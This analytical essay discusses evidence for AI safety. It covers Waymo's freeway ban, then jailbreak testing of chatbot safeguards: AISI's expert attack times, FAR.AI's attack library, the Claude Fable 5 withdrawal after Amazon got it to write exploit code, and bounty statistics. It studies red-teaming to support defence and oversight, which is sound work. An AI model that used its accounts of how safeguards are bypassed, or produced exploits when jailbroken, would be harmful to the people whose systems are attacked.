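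The ban is compatible with Waymo's good average, which covers surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would have missed the incidents on Highway 101, because nobody crashed, but the DMV treated them as a warning sign. A car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed could kill a road worker the first time it hits anyone, so it makes sense to count intrusions rather than wait for collisions. The ban may also add risk, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and without a freeway record nobody can say which choice is safer.

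Waymo had also tried to fix the problem before. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The DMV cited recurring intrusions despite corrective actions. After the first intrusion exposed a fault in the software, the later ones are evidence of a fault in how Waymo checks its repairs, which should lower confidence in its other fixes.

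A robotaxi recall usually means new software, and after any update the old crash record may no longer apply. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because new software could suddenly make the cars much more dangerous. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update could be responsible. Waymo did not directly address that possibility, but said it rigorously tests every major update.

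Waymo argues for combining versions because splitting the data leaves too few crashes in each part to analyze. This is a bigger problem for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. At its usual rate, it should have about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 23, and Waymo would probably notice within the month. But a version that was in fatal crashes twice as often as human drivers would still have a 47% chance of going a month without one.

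So Waymo could restart its mileage count for injuries after each major update, as long as the whole fleet gets the update at once. Updating every car at once would expose more people to a bad update, while starting with a few cars would be safer but produce evidence more slowly. For deaths, Waymo would never accumulate enough miles if it restarted the count after each major update. Koopman raised a version of this problem in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match human drivers, and only if no update ever added a defect. The 20-year estimate no longer applies because the fleet has grown so much, but the condition about updates still does.

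The crash record also depends on the remote staff whom Waymo's cars can contact for help in unusual situations. Cummings argues that safety claims should include details of that help. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry best practice. But if the staff became busier as the fleet grew, the cars could become less safe without any change to the software.

### What a developer has to show before the first mile

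When a company is deciding whether to release new software or start driving on freeways, it has no field record for either, so it has to rely on process evidence and test results. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products written mainly by Koopman and first published by the standards organization UL in 2020, calls for the developer to put these into a safety case.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to check the safety case, but it does not prescribe a test or set an acceptable crash rate. It lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider, so a developer is less likely to overlook one. The developer must also choose measurements that would show, once the cars are on the road, if part of the safety case is wrong. For example, to check the claim that a car stays out of closed lanes, the developer could measure how often a car enters one.

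Waymo has its own safety case and release process. It evaluates each candidate version against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations. One test compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. That standard is harder to meet than the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo's public summary does not include the scores a version must reach, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

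Simulation can provide some evidence about deaths before any driverless cars are on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but the sample consists of crashes caused by human mistakes. Robotaxis have driven into floodwater and through an active crime scene, and dozens of reconstructed crashes might not include anything similar. Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles fail or crash are routine for people.

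Waymo says its field record confirms that its release process works and should give people confidence when it expands to new places. If the process had approved many versions and the cars had injured fewer people under each, that would be decent evidence that it will approve a good one next time. This reasoning resembles the stepwise approach Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for aircraft, in which each period of safe operation helps justify a larger one. But the inference is weaker when the new roads contain hazards that the old ones did not. Waymo produced a good record on city streets, but it also judged its cars ready for freeways, where they kept driving into construction zones.

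California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Because the driverless cars are off the freeways, Waymo can't use new driverless freeway miles to show that the problems are fixed. It will have to persuade the DMV with closed-course trials, simulations, supervised driving and an explanation of why the June repair failed.

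## Measuring chatbot safeguards by the time it takes experts to defeat them

Waymo's crashes leave police reports, but a chatbot that helps someone plan a biological attack may leave no public record. Such attacks are also so rare that the absence of known cases would prove little. Most outcome evidence about chatbot safeguards therefore comes from tests in which experts play the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

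### Counting the attacker's hours

AISI's testers pose as malicious users and ask for things that the developer has trained the system to refuse. AISI measures how much time they spend before they find one method that works on a high proportion of these requests. For most of its comparisons, AISI also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to an attacker.

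Developers also report how many hours they spend attacking their own models, but those hours measure the effort put into testing. AISI's figure is a test result because it depends on how long the safeguards held.

AISI uses time partly because a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish better safeguards from worse ones if every system fails. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

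The report's main example compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI tested both for biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using an already public weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, and the tester had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI did not name either system.

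In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at AISI, Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gave two more comparisons. The table's last column shows how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, under an assumption explained below.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Chance of such a gap by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 5% |
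| One system, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 6% |
| Recent systems from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 18% |

Suppose that two systems are equally hard to break and that a tester has the same small chance of succeeding in each minute of work. Some searches will then end quickly and others will drag on. The chance that one system takes at least *r* times as long as the other is

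2 / (*r* + 1)

For a 42-fold gap, this is 2/43, or about 5%. So if AISI timed each system only once, a gap that large would be only moderately strong evidence that one system is harder to break, and a tenfold gap would be weak evidence.

Luck probably matters less than this in practice, because testers can try known attacks first. The second system also required a new jailbreak, while a public one defeated the first, and that difference is informative. But AISI chose this pair as an illustration, and a pair chosen because it is striking is more likely to be partly the result of luck.

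AISI's team also had six more months of experience when it attacked the second system, so the 40-fold difference may understate how much the safeguards improved. But AISI tells developers what it finds and helps them fix it. It says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Later systems may therefore resist AISI's favorite methods especially well, and an attacker using different methods might be faster.

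The measure also does not show how long a real attacker would need. OpenAI has given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and access to its safety monitor's reasoning, and has switched off some protections during testing. An ordinary attacker has none of this and may lose their account while trying. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. However, the first person to find a jailbreak can share it, and until the developer fixes it, everyone else may need only a few minutes. AISI also warns that getting a model to comply does not necessarily create a risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

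The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced "huge strides" in safeguards, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the progress "is not universal". As the second and third rows of the table show, some systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

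Access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, also affects how quickly its safeguards can be defeated. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy and cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. AISI's experts defeated the safeguards of open-weight models very quickly, in about the time they needed for poorly defended closed models.

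### Does effort explain which safeguards hold?

AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. If this is right, effort predicts outcomes in at least one part of AI safety.

AISI attributes the recent progress to three kinds of effort. Companies have added monitoring around their models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, developed new safety training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, and put more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Finding and fixing jailbreaks depends partly on outside researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

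The main rival explanation is that models resist jailbreaks better as they become more intelligent. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared the average attack success rate on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but Davies pointed out that the improvement was far smaller than the 40-fold gap.

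This is decent evidence against the rival explanation, but it doesn't show that effort accounts for the other 90%. A poor measure of capability would also lower the R², and Davies called GPQA flawed. The competition covered a range of harmful requests, while the large improvements AISI wants to explain are mostly in biological misuse.

The bigger gap in the argument is that AISI published no measure of effort, such as how many people worked on each system's safeguards, what the safeguards cost or how long they took to build, so outsiders can't calculate how closely effort and robustness are correlated. The argument also risks becoming circular if people infer from a company's strong safeguards that it worked hard on them. AISI has worked closely with the leading developers and has probably seen much of what they did, so its opinion deserves some weight. But it is still an opinion, and the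 published comparisons cover only a handful of systems.

The best evidence for AISI's conclusion comes from the model whose safeguards took 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer and the model's general capability were the same in both tests. Davies attributes the difference to dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests.

Even here, effort may not be the whole explanation. AISI notes that a category is easier to defend when it has few legitimate uses. Many programmers have good reasons to ask about security flaws, but few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer could therefore put equal work into both categories and still have stronger safeguards for biology. A good test would be to have a developer add a classifier for one new category, and have AISI time its experts on that category and an untouched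 one before and after the change.

A developer can also make its safeguards harder to defeat by blocking more requests, which takes very little work. A chatbot that refused every question about biology would be extremely hard to jailbreak for biological misuse, but useless to biologists. Measuring how long experts take to defeat the safeguards doesn't capture this loss of usefulness. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how often they block harmless requests alongside how easily people can bypass their safeguards.

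Effort isn't always enough to make safeguards effective. A company could spend years on classifiers for an open-weight model, and users could still switch them off. AISI reports only limited progress on protecting these models, even in academic research.

AISI's conclusion is also limited to effort that goes into defenses, not testing hours alone. Effort on biology is weak evidence of how a system will handle requests about hacking.

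### Two tests of GPT-5.6

The two kinds of hours can differ greatly, as OpenAI's July 2026 release of GPT-5.6 shows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of computing on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. Four private red-teaming organizations also tested the safeguards over more than a month.

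The automated search did improve the system. OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

That zero applies to one jailbreak. AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making fixes in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

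Someone who knew only about the 700,000 hours would probably have expected AISI to need longer. The hours may still have helped, since AISI might have needed only minutes without them. AISI had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Because of that help, and because this test covered cybersecurity, the result doesn't mean that safeguards have weakened since the 7-hour test.

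The same month, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the same model and found no universal jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on four companies' flagship models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They built attacks from a library of mostly public components and called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, four concerning weapons and one concerning cyberattacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts guided the choice of another 500.

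| Model | Universal jailbreaks among random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on either of the last two models, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in this library would work on them, compared with about 6% for Grok. This large and fairly certain difference supports AISI's finding that safeguards vary by developer.

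But the library didn't include attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses. AISI's testers could learn from each attempt, and they had inside information. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still be vulnerable to a skilled team working for a few hours. Timm and colleagues describe their standard as a minimum and say that a model that meets it may still be insecure.

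The expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Targeted work on biology would produce this pattern, while a general gain in intelligence should have helped in every area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, but gives no figures for what any company spent.

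### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Most published tests of safeguards report an attack success rate instead of expert time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these rates often gives no sound basis for concluding that one model is safer than another. For example, if one company reports that jailbreaks succeeded 5% of the time against its new model and a competitor reports 20%, the first model isn't necessarily safer.

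First, tests count success differently. Huang and colleagues had compared two jailbreaking methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. But the 31% method got one scored answer per request, while the 89% method got 392 answers, from which a program picked the most promising. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

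1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

A method that almost never works can look nearly perfect if it gets enough tries, so success rates based on different numbers of tries can't be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. Both ways of counting are valid, but the rate over many tries may be more relevant to security because a patient attacker can try hundreds of times.

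Second, the test requests may not be harmful, in which case a model gets a bad score for answering them helpfully. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

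Third, the judge makes mistakes. Tests often involve too many answers for people to read, so another AI model usually decides which attacks succeeded. The reported rate is then, on average,

(real success rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + (real failure rate × share of failures the judge wrongly counts)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but makes different kinds of mistakes:

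| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge wrongly counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge reads its answers. Another research team saw this in practice when two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The problem gets worse as safeguards improve. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, the reported success rate will be about 6%, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes.

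Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, check that the requests are harmful and report the judge's error rates for each system. The FAR.AI comparison meets much of this standard, since it used the same attacks on all four models and Timm and colleagues give error rates by model. Developers' own reports are harder to compare. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with newer scores, because its policies, graders and test data change. If one company's scores can't be compared over time, comparisons between companies are even less reliable.

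Expert time avoids some of these problems, because the testers can read the answers and judge whether an attack worked. But it has a version of the first problem. A time of seven hours is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, and AISI doesn't publish what access it had for each timing. AISI also sometimes tests a system before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. GovAI wants companies to report separately on each major way they offer a model, since a vetted researcher and a member of the public may use the same model with different safeguards.

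## Claude Fable 5: a thousand hours of testing, withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Fable 5's safeguards had also withstood a long search for universal jailbreaks. On June 12 the US government, which had learned of a narrower jailbreak, restricted who could use the model, and Anthropic withdrew it.

### What Anthropic reported at launch

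Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to a small group of organizations that protect important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote a fully working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 221 of 250 trials (88%) on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The company's next most capable model, Opus 4.8, did so in 9% of trials.

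The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers to detect requests about hacking. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers could therefore give an attacker much more help than Anthropic's earlier public models could.

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also reported in its launch post that an external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing".

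According to the system card, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours. The participants were attacking Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable's. Only a smaller, private bounty targeted Fable itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
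| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A partial jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more on another method | Several jailbreaks, none universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |

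If 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, the average attempt took 36 seconds. At that pace, the 2,000 private submissions would amount to only 20 hours of attacks on Fable, although participants may well have spent longer on each. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants could not rewind a conversation after a classifier blocked it, and that they could not run highly automated attacks because they had no programming access to the model.

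AISI's experts did better than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably get the model to complete one. AISI was still working on the jailbreak when Fable came out.

The launch post mentions only that AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. This is accurate, but the fuller account better indicates how long the safeguards might last. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and AISI's interim result is roughly consistent with that. AISI warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long its testers took, because they had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

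Anthropic wrote in the launch post that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to find that it could detect and stop attackers before they caused large-scale harm.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

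Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, during a call on another subject with White House officials, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

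Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

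Officials believed they had good evidence of a threat. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official as saying that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a jailbreak tolerable on a less capable model could be dangerous on Fable.

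Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything. The government's complaint was reasonable in principle, because Anthropic's safety plan depended on responding quickly to jailbreaks. If the company had dismissed a credible report, that would be process evidence against the plan. But the two sides disagree about what happened on the calls, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

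### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main reply was that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In later tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. She also said that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI.

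The test results are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not very dangerous. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Amazon and the government could repeat them. The results are weaker evidence that the jailbreak could not have produced something worse, because a method that gets past the classifiers on easy vulnerabilities might also work on ones that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that the reported technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe trying it on harder tasks, such as the Firefox exploits that Mythos 5 usually completes and Opus 4.8 usually doesn't. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, but offered no evidence for this.

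Anthropic also made the finding sound milder in its first statement than in its later account. On June 12 it said the model had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that the model had written the exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities Fable's classifiers are supposed to block, so at least one of Amazon's results seems to have been a failure by Anthropic's own standard, even if a weaker model could have written the same code.

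The order had causes besides the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic partly because it gave Mythos to a South Korean company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting over military use of the company's models.

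In July, Commerce Department under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because Fable's safeguards could be stronger than anyone else's and still too weak for a model with its abilities. But the government had no published standard for how strong safeguards had to be. A person close to Anthropic also said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald.

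### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

The Commerce Department kept the power to act again. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a license if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity.

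The 99% figure shows that Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon reported, but it is weak evidence about the next jailbreak. OpenAI also reduced the success rate of its best known attack on GPT-5.6 to 0%, and AISI still found others. FAR.AI provided better evidence for Fable's safeguards in July, when its 1,500 attacks included no universal jailbreak for Fable. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, so the original claim about the thousand hours was still true.

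### What the thousand hours prove

Suppose each hour of attack is an independent trial with the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one would put the discovery rate below about 1 per 333 hours, with 95% confidence. A popular model could easily attract 10,000 hours of attacks, for example from 1,000 people who each spend ten hours on it. At the highest rate consistent with the testing, they would find about 30 universal jailbreaks. Even one might cause serious harm, since whoever finds it can share it.

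The table shows how much the hours would prove about safeguards of different strengths.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance that 1,000 hours of testing find none | Chance that 10,000 hours of public attacks find at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 0.004% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 63% |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10% |

The testing would almost rule out safeguards that fail once every 100 hours. It would provide much less evidence against safeguards that fail once every 1,000 hours, although the public would almost certainly break those. It could hardly distinguish between the last two rows.

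Hours of testing are neither equal nor independent. An hour of AISI's time is worth more than an hour from someone trying attacks they found online, and AISI's partial success after a few hours suggests how large the difference can be. Testers also build on their earlier work. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one of its jailbreaks to the launch version of the safeguards. If a universal jailbreak takes a week of continuous expert work, 25 experts working for 40 hours each might find several, while a thousand people trying for an hour each would have almost no chance of finding one, even though both groups would report 1,000 hours.

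Participants who try the same well-known methods also repeat one another's work, so after the first few fail, further failures add little evidence. Attackers who can automate their work may get far more from an hour than the bounty's participants could. These factors make the real bound looser than 1 per 333 hours, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing who took part and how they spent their time. Anthropic's account of the bounty doesn't give the number of participants.

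The thousand hours of testing also measured something different from what prompted the shutdown. Testers found no universal jailbreaks, but they did find two narrow ones. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public attacks would produce about 20 more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 72. Readers of the system card should therefore have expected someone to find a narrow jailbreak soon after the launch, and Amazon's discovery was hardly evidence that the safeguards were worse than Anthropic had reported.

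### Why a test's size matters less than what it can distinguish

In July 2026, Kaur worked out how much evidence a clean test result provides. Suppose that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer with probability *u* on each prompt, and a safe one with a smaller probability *s*. After *n* independent prompts with no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is

((1 − *s*) / (1 − *u*))ⁿ

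Kaur applies this to a test with 520 prompts, and assumes that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, the ratio is

(0.995 / 0.99)⁵²⁰ ≈ 13.7

Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 93%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the same person should raise the 50% only to 56%.

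Testing more prompts gives stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should require a ratio of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, but 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. People who see the same test results can therefore reasonably disagree about a release if they disagree about how bad a failure would be. The government was thinking about attacks on banks and other critical systems, while Anthropic also had to consider what would be lost by withholding a useful product.

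It is better to use a test that safe and unsafe models are likely to answer differently. The formula also works for a whole red-teaming campaign if *u* is the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and *s* is the chance that it breaks a safe one. Kaur's campaign figures in this table are made up to illustrate the point.

| Test | Chance of a failure if unsafe | Chance of a failure if safe | Number of trials | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
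| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts, rare failures | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 |
| Fixed prompts, common failures | 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 13.7 |
| Campaign that rarely breaks safe models | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |

One clean result from the campaign in the third row is stronger evidence of safety than five from the campaign in the last row, although both break unsafe models 90% of the time. With fixed prompts and rare failures, matching that one result would take about 4,400 prompts. An attack success rate measures only how often a method works on the models that someone tried. To interpret a failed attack, the reader also needs to know how often it would have failed on a safe model.

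The number of trials is easy to exaggerate. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned. By this standard, the public bounty's 100,000 attempts amounted to far fewer than 100,000 trials, and its 1,000 hours probably included far fewer than 1,000 trials.

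The bounty also had no published comparison of the kind Kaur recommends, such as the same participants' results against safeguards known to be weak. Anthropic's automated attacker did have one. It completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable. This shows that the attacker can expose weak safeguards and that Fable's are much harder for it to beat. Most of the tasks were simple, though, and a skilled person might find methods that the program would not.

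Kaur's analysis also applies to a single failure. In the 520-prompt example, an unsafe model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is the safer one. At the lower rates, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is unsafe. A failure should therefore worry people more when a safe system would almost never produce it. If even the best safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic says, finding one is weak evidence that a safeguard is bad. Finding a universal jailbreak in a few minutes would be much stronger evidence.

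Kaur thinks it is harder to estimate how often a campaign breaks an acceptably safe model than how often it breaks an unsafe one, because someone first has to decide which models are acceptably safe. The government and Anthropic had not agreed on whether Fable was acceptably safe.

### A scale for deciding which jailbreaks matter

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It was developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring four things:

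| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

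The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.

Under this rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. A regulator using the scale would have had little reason to shut down Fable. That may be correct, but the scale builds in the argument that Anthropic had just made in its own defense. Amazon's involvement is somewhat reassuring because it reported the jailbreak, but Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

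When a jailbreak is scored by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. That is reasonable for a flaw defenders have had years to fix, but less so if the baseline rises because several companies have released models with the same dangerous ability. Each company could then point to the others' models, and every jailbreak would get a low score even as attackers gained more help overall.

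The scale could still make testing hours more informative. AISI, Amazon and the bounty's participants all found ways to get something past the safeguards, but "jailbreak" covers everything from a minor answer to a complete attack. If testers agreed on the levels, they could report how long it took to find the first jailbreak at each one. A company could also promise to withdraw a model if a jailbreak reached a certain level, and a government could say when it would step in.

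### The cost in blocked harmless requests

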